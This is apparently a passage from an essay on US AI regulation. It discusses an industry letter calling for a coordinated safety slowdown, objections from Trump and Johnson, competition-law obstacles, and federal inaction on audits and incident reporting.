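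Another complaint is that the framing suits the industry, because preparing for a slowdown lets companies appear responsible while they keep training, and the letter asks the government to do the work. President Trump found the industry's calls for regulation hard to believe. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. One answer is that the July letter does not ask for such rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to restrain themselves without waiting for permission. John Schulman, who signed the letter, also wants the companies to start voluntarily.

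Companies can certainly do more alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. But a company that slows down by itself may lose its place, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. If rivals agree to slow down together, they may break competition law. Companies therefore do need government help, even if asking for it is convenient. The complaint is more persuasive about which preparations governments adopt. If governments fund research into pacing but never require companies to report incidents, the industry will have got the half of the programme that demands little of it.

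Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mostly argued against acting at all. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Johnson warned that if the United States began to regulate AI, China would overtake it (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium and said that companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

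The argument about China has force against a one-sided moratorium, but much less against a testing team or a reporting duty, which would barely slow an American company. Johnson also said that Congress needed time to get the policy right and would do harm if it rushed into an emergency session. That is a good reason to hold hearings and draft bills before an emergency.

Kapoor and Narayanan observed in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps wanted these measures. They blame a government with too many points at which somebody can block a decision. A single official can issue an order against one company, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.
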